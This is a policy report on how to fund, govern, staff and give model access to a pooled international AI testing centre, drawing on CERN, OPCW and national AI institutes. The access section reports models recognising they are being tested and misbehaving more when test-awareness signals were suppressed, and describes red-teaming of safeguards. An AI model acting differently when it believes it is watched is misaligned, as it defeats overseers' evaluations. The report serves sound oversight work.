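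To build the reserve over five years, the members would have to contribute an extra €10 million a year, or 10 per cent on top of the ordinary budget. They should also settle who owns the reserve. If A could take back its 22 per cent share on leaving, the reserve would fall to €39 million and last about 21 months.

CERN's Convention allows working capital funds and requires more than one year's notice of withdrawal. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice. A state that gave notice at any time in 2027 would remain a member until the end of 2028, so its notice period would range from about one year to almost two, depending on the month.

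A member can also harm the centre by staying but not paying. At CERN, a member loses its vote only once its unpaid contributions exceed the total due for the current and previous years. In the invented example, A could owe €44 million, nearly the whole reserve, before it lost its vote. An AI centre could instead suspend the vote after one year's arrears, with an exception, like CERN's, for a member that cannot pay for reasons outside its control.

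These calculations assume that one member leaves at a time. If A and B left together over the same dispute, the gap would be €42 million a year and the reserve would last 14 months. The size of the reserve should therefore depend on which members are likely to act together, as well as on the largest single share.

### What testing costs now

Governments publish some funding figures for their national institutes, and these vary widely. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received \$10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. A House committee has advanced a bill that would authorise \$20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money.

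The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July 2026 that the centre would eventually need much more, closer to \$100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He had proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI needed. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, agreed at the same hearing that CAISI could use more money, because testing experts can easily earn more at private companies.

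CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose budget may make this difficult. For fiscal 2027, NIST has requested \$17 million more for AI, some of it to expand CAISI (NIST, 2026). The same request would cut the budget line for all of NIST's laboratory programmes from \$843.9 million to \$729.2 million, so other researchers there would lose money while funding for AI testing grew.

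The UK is spending more. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October, without dividing it into yearly amounts. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the British science and technology department. The main spending tables for 2026–27 in DSIT (2026) don't list AISI separately, so they don't show its annual cost. In 2024, Canada started with less, promising its institute C\$50 million over five years.

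None of these figures separates staff from computing. If 100 specialists cost €200,000 each per year, including pensions and offices, staff would take up €20 million a year, a fifth of the invented budget above. Computing costs are harder to estimate because they depend on how thoroughly the centre tests each model.

AISI warned in July 2026 that tests with small computing budgets can understate what a model can do. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A payer that wants a reassuring result can therefore probably make the model look safer by keeping the computing budget low, without interfering with the report. To guard against this, the members could set a minimum amount of computing for each kind of test and publish the amount used with every result.

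National funding can also be disrupted for reasons unrelated to testing. In the summer of 2026 ministers were setting up a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, told them that such a change takes 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. He asked for assurances that AISI would not lose momentum. A pooled centre with several funders would be less vulnerable to a reorganisation in any one government.

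### Should developers pay for their own tests?

Developers could pay a fee for each model the centre tests. The centre's income would then rise with its workload, and taxpayers would not have to cover a cost that profitable companies create. A fee could also stop companies from sending the centre work they could easily do themselves.

The objection to charging developers for tests is that the centre would depend on the companies it judges. If it charged €2 million per model and one developer sent ten models a year, a quarrel with that developer could cost the centre €20 million a year. Staff would know this, and it could push them towards lenient reports even if nobody asked for one. Fees also make voluntary testing less attractive, and small developers may be unable to afford them.

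A tester can refuse fees and still depend on developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand models and relies on developers' goodwill. A developer that dislikes a result can already withhold its next model, and paying a fee would give it a second way to apply pressure.

Some in the industry would rather have governments pay more. The trade body techUK had asked for an increase in AISI's funding, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the extra £120 million "a welcome win". This is understandable, since a well-funded public tester lends credibility to companies' products at no charge to them.

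Developers may also contribute in kind. The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The lab's task is to detect biological threats, so the conflict of interest is less direct than at an institute that tests the two companies' models. But a testing centre that accepted credits on this scale would find them hard to replace. The companies also set the price of their own models, so £200 million in credits may cost them much less than that.

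A shared body can be funded mainly by fees, as the European Medicines Agency is. It gets about nine-tenths of its income from fees charged to drug companies, and it pays national agencies to do much of the assessment. However, a company needs EU approval before it can sell a new medicine in the EU, and it cannot punish a strict assessor by taking its application to another one. An AI centre that relied on voluntary testing would lack this protection.

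A common fund can separate the tester's income from any particular client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tried this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, and published the results in 2013. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to wrongly report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it does not show how much the central pool achieved alone. A centre that wanted the same effect should probably copy the repeat measurements too.

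Since the late 1970s, oil importers have paid an international levy that finances the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which compensate people harmed by tanker spills. A company pays if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year, and its payment rises with the amount it receives. The Funds' secretariat in London bills the companies directly. The member states decide how much to raise, and the companies have no vote, however much they pay.

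The system's weak point is that it relies on each state to report which companies received oil and how much. Some states have reported late or not at all, which makes it hard to bill their importers. The United States has stayed out and runs its own fund, but the international system can work without it because the levy falls on oil arriving in member states, wherever the tanker or its owner comes from.

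States could charge AI developers in the same way, on sales in the members' markets. If those sales came to €50 billion a year, a levy of 0.2 per cent would raise €100 million. The amount would not depend on how many models a company submitted or how they scored, so the centre would not lose income by testing strictly. But the developers' home states might treat the levy as a tax on their companies and retaliate.

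The levy would also depend on very few payers. If one company had 60 per cent of the sales, it would pay €60 million, nearly three times what the richest member pays in the invented example. A ceiling of 22 per cent would not help with fewer than five large developers. The members could instead use the levy for computing and pay the staff from their own assessed contributions. If a company then left their markets, the centre would have to run fewer tests for a while but could keep the people who know how to run them.

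## Votes, offices and staff, and how they rotate

A member's share of the votes does not have to match its share of the funding. The members of a testing centre would have to agree on its budget, its programme, which models it tests and when it releases the findings. A voting rule that suits budget decisions could let one government block the publication of a test result, so the founders should choose a rule for each type of decision.

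### Who can block a decision

The invented centre in the funding example has ten members. Member A pays 22 per cent of the budget, B 20, C 15, D 12.5, E 10, F 7.5, G 6 and H 5, and I and J pay 1 per cent each. The table shows the smallest groups that could block a decision under different rules.

| Rule | What a decision needs | Smallest groups that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No member objects | Any one member |
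| One vote per state | Seven of the ten members (two-thirds) | Any four members |
| Votes weighted by contribution | Members paying two-thirds of the budget | A with B, C or D; or B with C |
| Double majority | Seven members, who together pay at least 51 per cent | Any four members; A and B with one of C to F; or A, C and D |

Under consensus, J could hold up a budget of €100 million to which it contributes €1 million. With one vote per state, the seven smallest payers, D to J, could adopt a budget over the objections of A, B and C, which would pay 57 per cent of it. With weighted votes, A to D together have 69.5 per cent of the votes and could set the whole programme even if the other six objected.

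A double majority, which CERN's Finance Committee used in 2010, is probably the best rule for the budget because it protects both large and small payers. However, it gives more groups a way to block the budget. The founders could limit the damage by letting last year's budget continue until the members agree on a new one. A member that wanted cuts could still gain by blocking, because salaries and computing needs would rise while the budget stayed the same.

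### Choosing the models

Votes on which models to test are riskier, because a government may want to protect a company. Suppose A is the home state of a large developer. Under consensus, A alone could block a test of that developer's model. It would need three allies if each state had one vote, but only one of B, C or D if votes were weighted.

The members could bar A from voting on its own companies. A decision would then need six of the other nine members, so A would need four allies to block it. With weighted votes it would need two, such as C and D. Barring A helps, but members could still trade favours, and a group of rivals could vote to test one country's models again and again. Voting on each model would also be slow if the council met only once or twice a year.

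The members would do better to vote in advance on general criteria, such as the computing power used to train a model or its score on a standard test, and let the centre's director apply them. They could keep the power to stop a particular test but make that power hard to use.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a rule of this kind. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance, must carry out a short-notice "challenge inspection" if any member demands one. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the country that asked for the inspection nor the one facing it may vote. No state used the procedure in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well it would work in a real dispute.

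If the AI centre copied the rule, eight of its ten members would have to vote against a test to stop it. Member A could not vote on a model from its own company, so any two of the other nine could keep that test going.

### Releasing the findings

A would need the same allies to block the release of a finding as to block a test. But when deciding whether to block a release, it would already know the result, and so would know how much it would gain from a veto.

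Governments that control an investigation can end it, as happened with the OPCW's work in Syria. In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who had used chemical weapons there. The team blamed Syrian government forces for four attacks and Islamic State for three, according to *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever* (Arias, 2025), written by the OPCW's director-general at the time. Russia then vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, which expired in November 2017.

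In June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to give the task to the OPCW's own secretariat. By June 2025 its investigators had found Syrian government forces responsible in five more cases and Islamic State in one. OPCW (2026) lists four reports that identify Syria as a perpetrator, the latest from January 2026. After the single two-thirds majority vote in 2018, members did not have to vote on each finding, so Syria's allies had no further chance to block one.

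This arrangement does not stop governments from attacking the organisation. Clingendael's *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (2017) quotes Russia's complaint that a group of countries was turning the OPCW into an instrument of "political and economic pressure and blackmail". Russia was objecting to the Executive Council's November 2016 decision on Syria. Governments had voted on that decision, so it was easier to dismiss as political than a laboratory result would be.

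Many technical bodies keep political members out of their findings because a government that can veto a result will come under pressure from its own companies to do so. Readers may also suspect that the members bargained over the result, even if nobody did. EMEP avoids this by having its centres do the calculations while governments handle the negotiations.

One argument for involving governments more closely is that they find it hard to disown a text they have approved. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, government delegates approve the summary of each main report line by line. But in April 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from one summary, although the scientists kept that material in the full report. A week of negotiation over a summary is acceptable when reports appear several years apart, but it would be too slow for tests of a model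 that is about to be released.

One compromise would be to copy how air accident investigators handle comments from governments. Under international aviation rules, they send a draft report to the states most closely involved, which normally have 60 days to comment. If the investigators reject a comment, the state can ask them to attach it to the report. The AI centre could shorten the deadline to a few days. A's government could then publicly dispute a finding but not suppress it.

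The members could agree in advance on which kinds of dangerous details to withhold, and let the director decide each case. The centre should still publish the model's name, the test date and the overall result, because otherwise a home state could claim that every embarrassing finding was a security secret.

### A chair that changes every year

The chair of the OPCW's Executive Council changes every year. Ecuador's ambassador had replaced Romania's by July 2024 (OPCW, 2024), and Germany took over from Ecuador a year later (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session*, 2025). Small countries get the same one-year turn as large ones, and no government holds the chair long enough to fill the agenda with its own priorities.

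If the chair rotates every year, each chair leaves having barely learned the job. In a ten-member centre, each country would also wait nine years between turns, and by then most of the diplomats who remembered its last turn would have moved on. The chair would sometimes go to a country with no AI specialists. Two-year terms would give each chair more time to learn but double the wait.

The founders could reduce these problems by limiting the chair to running meetings and having the next chair serve first as deputy. The director would provide continuity. The OPCW's director-general serves a four-year term, renewable once, according to the convention's text on acts.co.za, so a director who serves both terms will work with about eight chairs.

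A rotating chair can also cause disputes among members. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) chooses its annual chair by consensus among 57 states. Russia blocked Estonia from chairing in 2024, and the members agreed on Malta only about a month before the year began. A fixed order, such as alphabetical order, avoids that decision. But it may put a developer's home state in the chair during a dispute over that developer, so the deputy should chair those meetings.

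The International Network has assigned its lead more informally. The United States was the first chair. When the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the UK's role as coordinator, it set no end date and did not mention rotation. The UK was a sensible choice for its competence, since AISI is one of the largest institutes. The role also adds to the influence the UK already had, because several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note.

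The Network divides some of the work by subject. AISI reported after the 2026 meeting in Seoul that Singapore's institute wrote about how to test whole AI systems rather than only the models inside them, while the Canadian and French institutes took on other questions. This lets a smaller institute lead on a subject it knows well without running everything else for a year.

The Network publishes the points about methods that its members can agree on and leaves the rest open. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* both present one such list. Consensus works well enough here because a disagreement only makes the list shorter. It would work less well for a centre that had to decide within days whether to report a dangerous capability.

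### Tiers of membership

Before the Network's first meeting in November 2024, three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested a more formal structure. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, noted that it had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They proposed these tiers:

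| Tier | Who belongs | Part in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Core members | Countries with an established AI safety institute or equivalent | Full voting rights |
| Associate members | Countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning | They attend but have no vote |
| Observers | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | None, though they can advise working groups |

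A small secretariat would have permanent posts for the countries with the most developed institutes, which the researchers expected to be the UK and the US. The other core members would take turns in one to three more posts. If all ten members of the Network were core members, each of the other eight would hold a post between an eighth and three-eighths of the time.

The permanent posts would preserve knowledge. The membership tiers would allow the Network to include countries that core members do not fully trust. Adan and colleagues suggest that some Chinese participants could join as associates or observers. To avoid real or apparent capture by industry, Adan and colleagues would admit companies only as observers.

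The proposal was for a network and would fit a pooled centre less well. Countries without an institute most need a shared centre, but they would have no vote in it, and their parliaments may not want to pay for it on those terms. Limiting the vote also makes decisions easier to block. If only A to F were core members of the invented centre and decisions needed two-thirds of their votes, A would need two allies to block a decision, compared with three when all ten can vote.

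Permanent posts are suitable only if the leading institutes stay competent and cooperative. Under this plan, the United States would probably have held one when its government stopped American laboratories from giving AISI early access to models in 2026. Having members review each post every five years would preserve most of the knowledge and let them respond if an institute became less competent or stopped cooperating.

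### Employees or people on loan

A centre can employ its own staff or borrow them. Under a secondment, the person keeps a post and usually a salary at home.

| | Direct employment | Secondment |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The centre decides on pay and renewal | The home employer controls the person's later career |
| Pay | All members pay, on one scale | Each lender pays, so people in the same job may earn very different amounts |
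| Security clearance | The centre has to arrange new vetting | The person may already have a clearance, if the host accepts it |
| Conflicts of interest | Mainly past or future jobs at AI companies | Also the home government's interest in its own companies |
| Skills for poorer members | Good staff may never go home | The person should return, but the home office has to cope meanwhile |

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the OPCW's staff to seek or take instructions from any government. Evaluators on loan from a government could sincerely make the same promise, but they will soon need promotions at home, where ministers may hold it against them if their report delayed a national company's product. The centre could keep staff on loan off tests of models from their own countries and have its permanent employees sign every report.

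Direct employees can have conflicts of interest too. They may still own shares in a developer they used to work for, or may not want to offend one they hope to join. The centre could require staff to sell such shares and tell their manager about job offers. Barring staff from joining a developer for a year after they leave would also help, but many good candidates would refuse that condition unless the centre paid them during that year.

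Security clearance is an obstacle to hiring internationally. According to AISI's careers page, for posts that need clearance, the lower levels of British vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level at least ten. An international centre that copied these rules would exclude most of its members' citizens. Borrowed staff could start sooner if the host accepted their own governments' checks.

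Secondment is cheap for the centre but favours countries that can spare people. A government with three AI specialists will not readily lend one, even if that person would return with valuable skills. The centre could pay the salaries of both the specialist and a temporary replacement. At the €200,000 per specialist assumed in the funding example, ten such places would cost €2 million a year, or 2 per cent of the €100 million budget, plus the replacements' salaries. The specialists might still leave government afterwards, since AI companies recruit in poorer countries too.

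A centre would probably need both directly employed and seconded staff. AISI has both, judging by its advertisement for a Research Engineer, which says benefits may differ for people who join on secondment.

### The seven-year limit at the OPCW

The OPCW's members decided in 1999 that nearly all its professional staff should serve for no more than seven years. The limit, which does not apply to translators or support staff, opens posts to more nationalities, brings in people with recent experience and stops anyone from treating a post as personal property.

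The members have made exceptions almost ever since. In 2003 they set average turnover at one-seventh of the staff a year, but allowed the director-general, until 2009, to keep some people longer (OPCW, 2003). The organisation had opened in 1997, so without this exception many of its first employees would have had to leave at around the same time. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Report of the Director-General Staff Tenure Policy* (2021) lists later exceptions. In 2011 the members let staff who verified the destruction of chemical weapons stay for up to ten years, an exception that lasted until April 2016. From 2014 the OPCW could rehire former inspectors for up to three years if it found no other qualified candidates with relevant experience.

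In November 2023, OPCW members acknowledged that the organisation's tenure policy might keep the secretariat from working as well as it could. They allowed up to three one-year extensions, for no more than ten posts at a time (OPCW, 2023), but could not agree on rehiring other former staff. Some countries feared that rehiring would further disadvantage regions that already had too few posts, according to the *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*, written by the two ambassadors who led the talks (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023).

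Less than two years later, the OPCW's Executive Council accepted an arrangement that lets former staff compete for selected posts, normally after a break of at least three years (OPCW, 2025). They can serve another seven years, but no more than 20 rehired staff can serve at once. The Council will review the arrangement in 2027.

Governments' 2023 admission that the tenure limit causes problems is fairly good evidence that it does, because many of them also benefit from the posts it frees. Clingendael observed in 2017 that constant turnover made it harder for the OPCW to keep up with chemistry, though few people were complaining loudly at the time. Neither source measures whether inspections got worse. In 2023 the OPCW finished verifying the destruction of all declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes, so the limit did not prevent it from completing its largest task.

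Other organisations make it easier to keep the staff they most need. IRENA found that professional staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency normally serve for five years, and for seven at most, but the agency can keep people in essential functions until retirement. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does economic research, can make a contract open-ended after five years.

### What a service limit costs

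If everyone at a centre stayed for exactly $T$ years and departures were spread evenly, $1/T$ of the staff would leave each year. That is 14 per cent with a seven-year limit and 33 per cent with a three-year limit. Actual turnover will be higher because some people leave before they reach the limit.

If a newcomer needs $m$ years to become useful, the centre loses a share $m/T$ of its staff time. With six months of learning, that is

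$$\frac{0.5}{7} \approx 7\% \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{0.5}{3} \approx 17\%.$$

For 100 specialists, this equals losing about 7 or 17 of them for a whole year. At €200,000 per specialist, the lost time would cost €1.4 million or €3.3 million.

These figures assume that someone starts on the day the previous person leaves. If recruitment and vetting leave each post empty for $v$ years, the share becomes

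$$\frac{m+v}{T+v}.$$

If each post stood vacant for six months and each newcomer then spent six months learning, the centre would lose 13 per cent of its capacity under the seven-year limit and 29 per cent under the three-year one. Recruiting a replacement before the post becomes vacant would avoid much of this loss, but the centre would have to pay two people for a while. The formula also counts newcomers as contributing nothing while they learn and working at full capacity afterwards. In reality they do some work early on, but they also take up colleagues' time.

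In 2021 IRENA estimated that relaxing its own seven-year limit for professional staff would save \$4.2 million over ten years, about 2 per cent of a staff bill of \$186.5 million. The estimate covers pay, recruitment and departure costs but not the cost of lost knowledge. The direct saving was small even though IRENA's director-general, who wanted to relax the limit, had reason to show a large one. The stronger objection to the limit was that nearly all the staff would have to be replaced within ten years.

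For an AI centre, a seven-year limit might be less disruptive than the formula suggests. If evaluators stay for an average of three years because companies offer them better jobs, a third of them will leave each year anyway. The limit would then affect only the few who want to stay, who may be the ones who know why the centre built its tests as it did. But some AI skills go out of date quickly, and a person who left industry seven years ago may know little about how companies now train their models.

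A seven-year limit with extensions for a small number of posts, as at the OPCW, seems reasonable. A three-year limit would make sense only for borrowed staff, whose employers want them back. The centre should also give its first recruits contracts of different lengths, because if it hired 100 people in its first year and kept them all to the limit, they would all leave in the same year.

### How the UK recruits evaluators

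AISI has recruited staff from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express. Xander Davies, an American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, leads a team that tries to break through the safeguards on AI models. Foreign citizens can evidently do some of AISI's most sensitive work, despite the residence rules for vetting.

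Most of AISI's offers for technical posts are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its 2026 advertisement for a *Software Engineer*. AISI adds a "technical allowance" to the base salary because ordinary civil service pay would be too low. At one of the middle levels, for instance, the base salary is £61,620 and the allowance is at least £43,380, for a total of £105,000 or more. AISI also pays 28.97 per cent of the base salary into a pension, but nothing on the allowance.

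A 2025 advertisement copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Software Engineer* gives lower base salaries but the same totals for the levels it lists. Between the two advertisements, AISI raised base pay by 10 to 12 per cent and cut the allowance by the same amount in pounds. New recruits got a better pension but no rise in total salary, while private employers were raising salaries. Xcede, a recruitment firm, found increases of 8 to 20 per cent in several British technology jobs during 2025 in its survey *UK Tech Salaries Rise as Artificial Intelligence Talent Demand Surges* (2026).

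Comparisons with the wider market suggest a moderate gap in pay. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* cites research by the SANS Institute, a security training company, which found that specialists who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses can earn up to \$220,000, or about £164,000. Xcede puts pay for heads of AI and research science at up to £181,000. Both figures are maximums from firms with an interest in the job market. They also cover employers in general, and leading AI developers probably pay considerably more, especially when company shares are included.

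Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite the lower pay. Some evaluators presumably value access to unreleased models and the chance to influence policy. A new international centre would have to earn a similar reputation, and people who care mainly about access would lose interest if developers stopped sending it models.

A centre with the usual tax exemption would have one advantage over AISI, which is higher take-home pay for the same salary. A single person earning £145,000 in the UK keeps about £89,000 after income tax and national insurance, before any pension contributions. An exempt employee could keep the whole £145,000. Someone paying British tax would need a salary of about £251,000 to take home that much. Members might respond by setting lower salaries, as international organisations often do. If the host taxed its own citizens,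 engineers recruited locally would take home much less than foreign colleagues doing the same work.

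## Getting models, computing power and a safe place to test

An AI model is harder for a government to inspect than the air over its territory or a container of waste at its border, because the model is a file on a private company's servers. The company can refuse to let a centre test it, and the company's home state can forbid the company to agree. The company can also change the model between the test and the release, so evaluators need a way to check that they tested the version customers will use.

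### From the public interface to the weights

What a centre can conclude about a model depends on how much of it the developer opens up.

| Form of access | What testers can find out | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get the model to do | What it could do without its safeguards |
| Version with reduced safeguards | Roughly how capable it is | How hard the safeguards are to break |
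| Internal reasoning | How it reached an answer, and whether it noticed the test | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Weights | What a thief could do with it, and some of what happens inside it | Much of the internal activity, which researchers only partly understand |
| Work on the developer's premises | Any of the above, plus training records and internal controls | Anything the developer keeps out of the room |

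Suppose testers give a released model 100 hacking tasks through the public interface. It refuses 75, solves 15 and fails 10. The model can solve at least 15 of the tasks, but it might be able to solve as many as 90, because nobody knows how it would have done on the 75 it refused.

Testing a version without safeguards removes most of this uncertainty. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI tested OpenAI models in this form on Zero Energy, a simulated company network built to be hard to attack. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A customer using the versions with safeguards might make no progress. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description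 of the models' ability, since better tools or a bigger budget could improve the results. But a well-run company might be harder to attack, because the test network had no human defenders and AISI had switched off some of the network's protections.

Testers also need the guarded version to see how well the safeguards hold. If $n$ independent attempts to break the safeguards all fail, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below $3/n$, or 1 per cent after 300 failures. Real attackers learn from their failures, so this figure is optimistic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its launch. None of them found a universal method for breaking the safeguards. The US government restricted the model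 soon afterwards, over what Anthropic understood to be a much narrower method.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read some of GPT-5's reasoning in 2025 and found that the model sometimes recognised it was in a test. Good behaviour in a test that a model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

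Testers who have a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can retrain it to stop refusing requests, or alter its internal activity and see what changes. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals associated with being tested, and the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. An outsider using the public interface could not have run that experiment. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues for deeper access in general. Developers have a strong reason to resist sharing the weights, because they cannot recall a stolen copy. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes giving a government agency investigating an incident extensive access to the model's inputs and outputs and some access to its internals.

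Testers can avoid moving the weights by working on the developer's premises. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies that signed the accord in September 2026 have since promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). A pooled centre could ask for the same access. Its staff would then need visas from the developer's home state, even if the centre's own laboratory were elsewhere.

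### Keeping the weights and the questions secret

Testers want to protect their questions, much as developers want to protect their weights. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US national institute. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, scoring well without being better at the subject. Scale therefore withheld its questions. But evaluators who test a model through an interface send their questions to the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, though a breach would be hard for the centre to detect.

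A secure enclave can protect both the developer's model and the centre's test questions. It is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer and the centre first agree on a test program. The enclave issues a signed certificate that identifies the program it is running, and both sides check the certificate before sending in their encrypted material. The program then runs the questions through the model and releases only the scores they agreed to share.

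The program can also calculate a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. If the developer lets the centre check the fingerprint of the released version, the centre can confirm that the released model is the one it tested.

The US institute has worked on evaluations of this kind with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing data without handing it over. OpenMined had earlier tried an enclave in a pilot with Anthropic and AISI, using a small, old model and public data. The pilot showed that the idea works, but a frontier model needs many linked processors, all of which must be protected.

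Enclaves also have weaknesses that matter for a pooled centre. Both sides have to trust the few companies that make the processors, most of them American. In 2025 researchers extracted secret keys from several types of enclave by attaching equipment to the memory, and whoever controls the building could do the same. Evaluators also often need more than scores. After a hacking test that lasts for days, they need to read the logs to learn whether the model failed because of its limits or a fault in the test. Those logs contain both the tester's questions and the developer's secrets, so the two sides would have to agree on who may read them.

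### Voluntary agreements in the US and the UK

The first American agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST announced that the US institute would give both companies feedback on safety "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute". Agreements with three more developers followed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The institute has since changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). It still relies on voluntary agreements.

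President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Developers can voluntarily submit their most advanced models for a security review before release. The government first proposed a review of up to 90 days, then cut it to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. In early August, the White House finalised the framework for testing models' hacking ability, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

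Under the review described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies build a secret benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access to a covered model before it goes to "trusted partners", who are chosen to receive it early. The article criticises the government for publishing no criteria for choosing these partners. Without such criteria, a pooled centre would not know how to qualify as one.

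The Indian Express reports that the British agreements are also voluntary. AISI is a directorate of the British science and technology department, so a developer that signs with it deals with one government and one set of secrecy rules.

A pooled centre would have to negotiate its own agreement with each developer, or persuade developers to let a national institute share its access, because it could not simply take over either country's agreements. The 2024 plan for joint feedback is a precedent for sharing between two close allies, but developers would probably be more cautious with ten or twenty governments.

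The American institute may also have less to share than before. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the institute had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report to it informally. A shared centre that relied on the institute for access would probably depend on the White House too.

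### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks in the EU, or to check whether the developer complies if documents have not settled the question. It can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

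The Act applies to models on the EU market and exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Commission can therefore order a test of a model that Europeans already use, but probably not of one that a developer is still preparing or offers only in the United States, which is where a testing centre would most need this power. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters in October that the Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, CNA reported. That may be true of systems on sale in Europe, but it is harder to defend for models that could cause damage in Europe from a server elsewhere.

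The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so it could in principle use specialists from a pooled centre. They would be working for the Commission, and the centre's other members would have no right to the results. But the Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Each member outside the EU would need such an arrangement, and a member without an AI regulator might not qualify.

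Developers that sign the code of practice accompanying the Act agree, with some exceptions, to use qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. A pooled centre could also seek access to models by offering to do this work, but developers choose the evaluator and could pick a more lenient one.

### The June directive against foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards.

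The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A similar rule covers "deemed re-exports", so if an American company sends controlled technology to a laboratory in Norway with permission, the laboratory may still need separate permission before it lets a Brazilian colleague use it.

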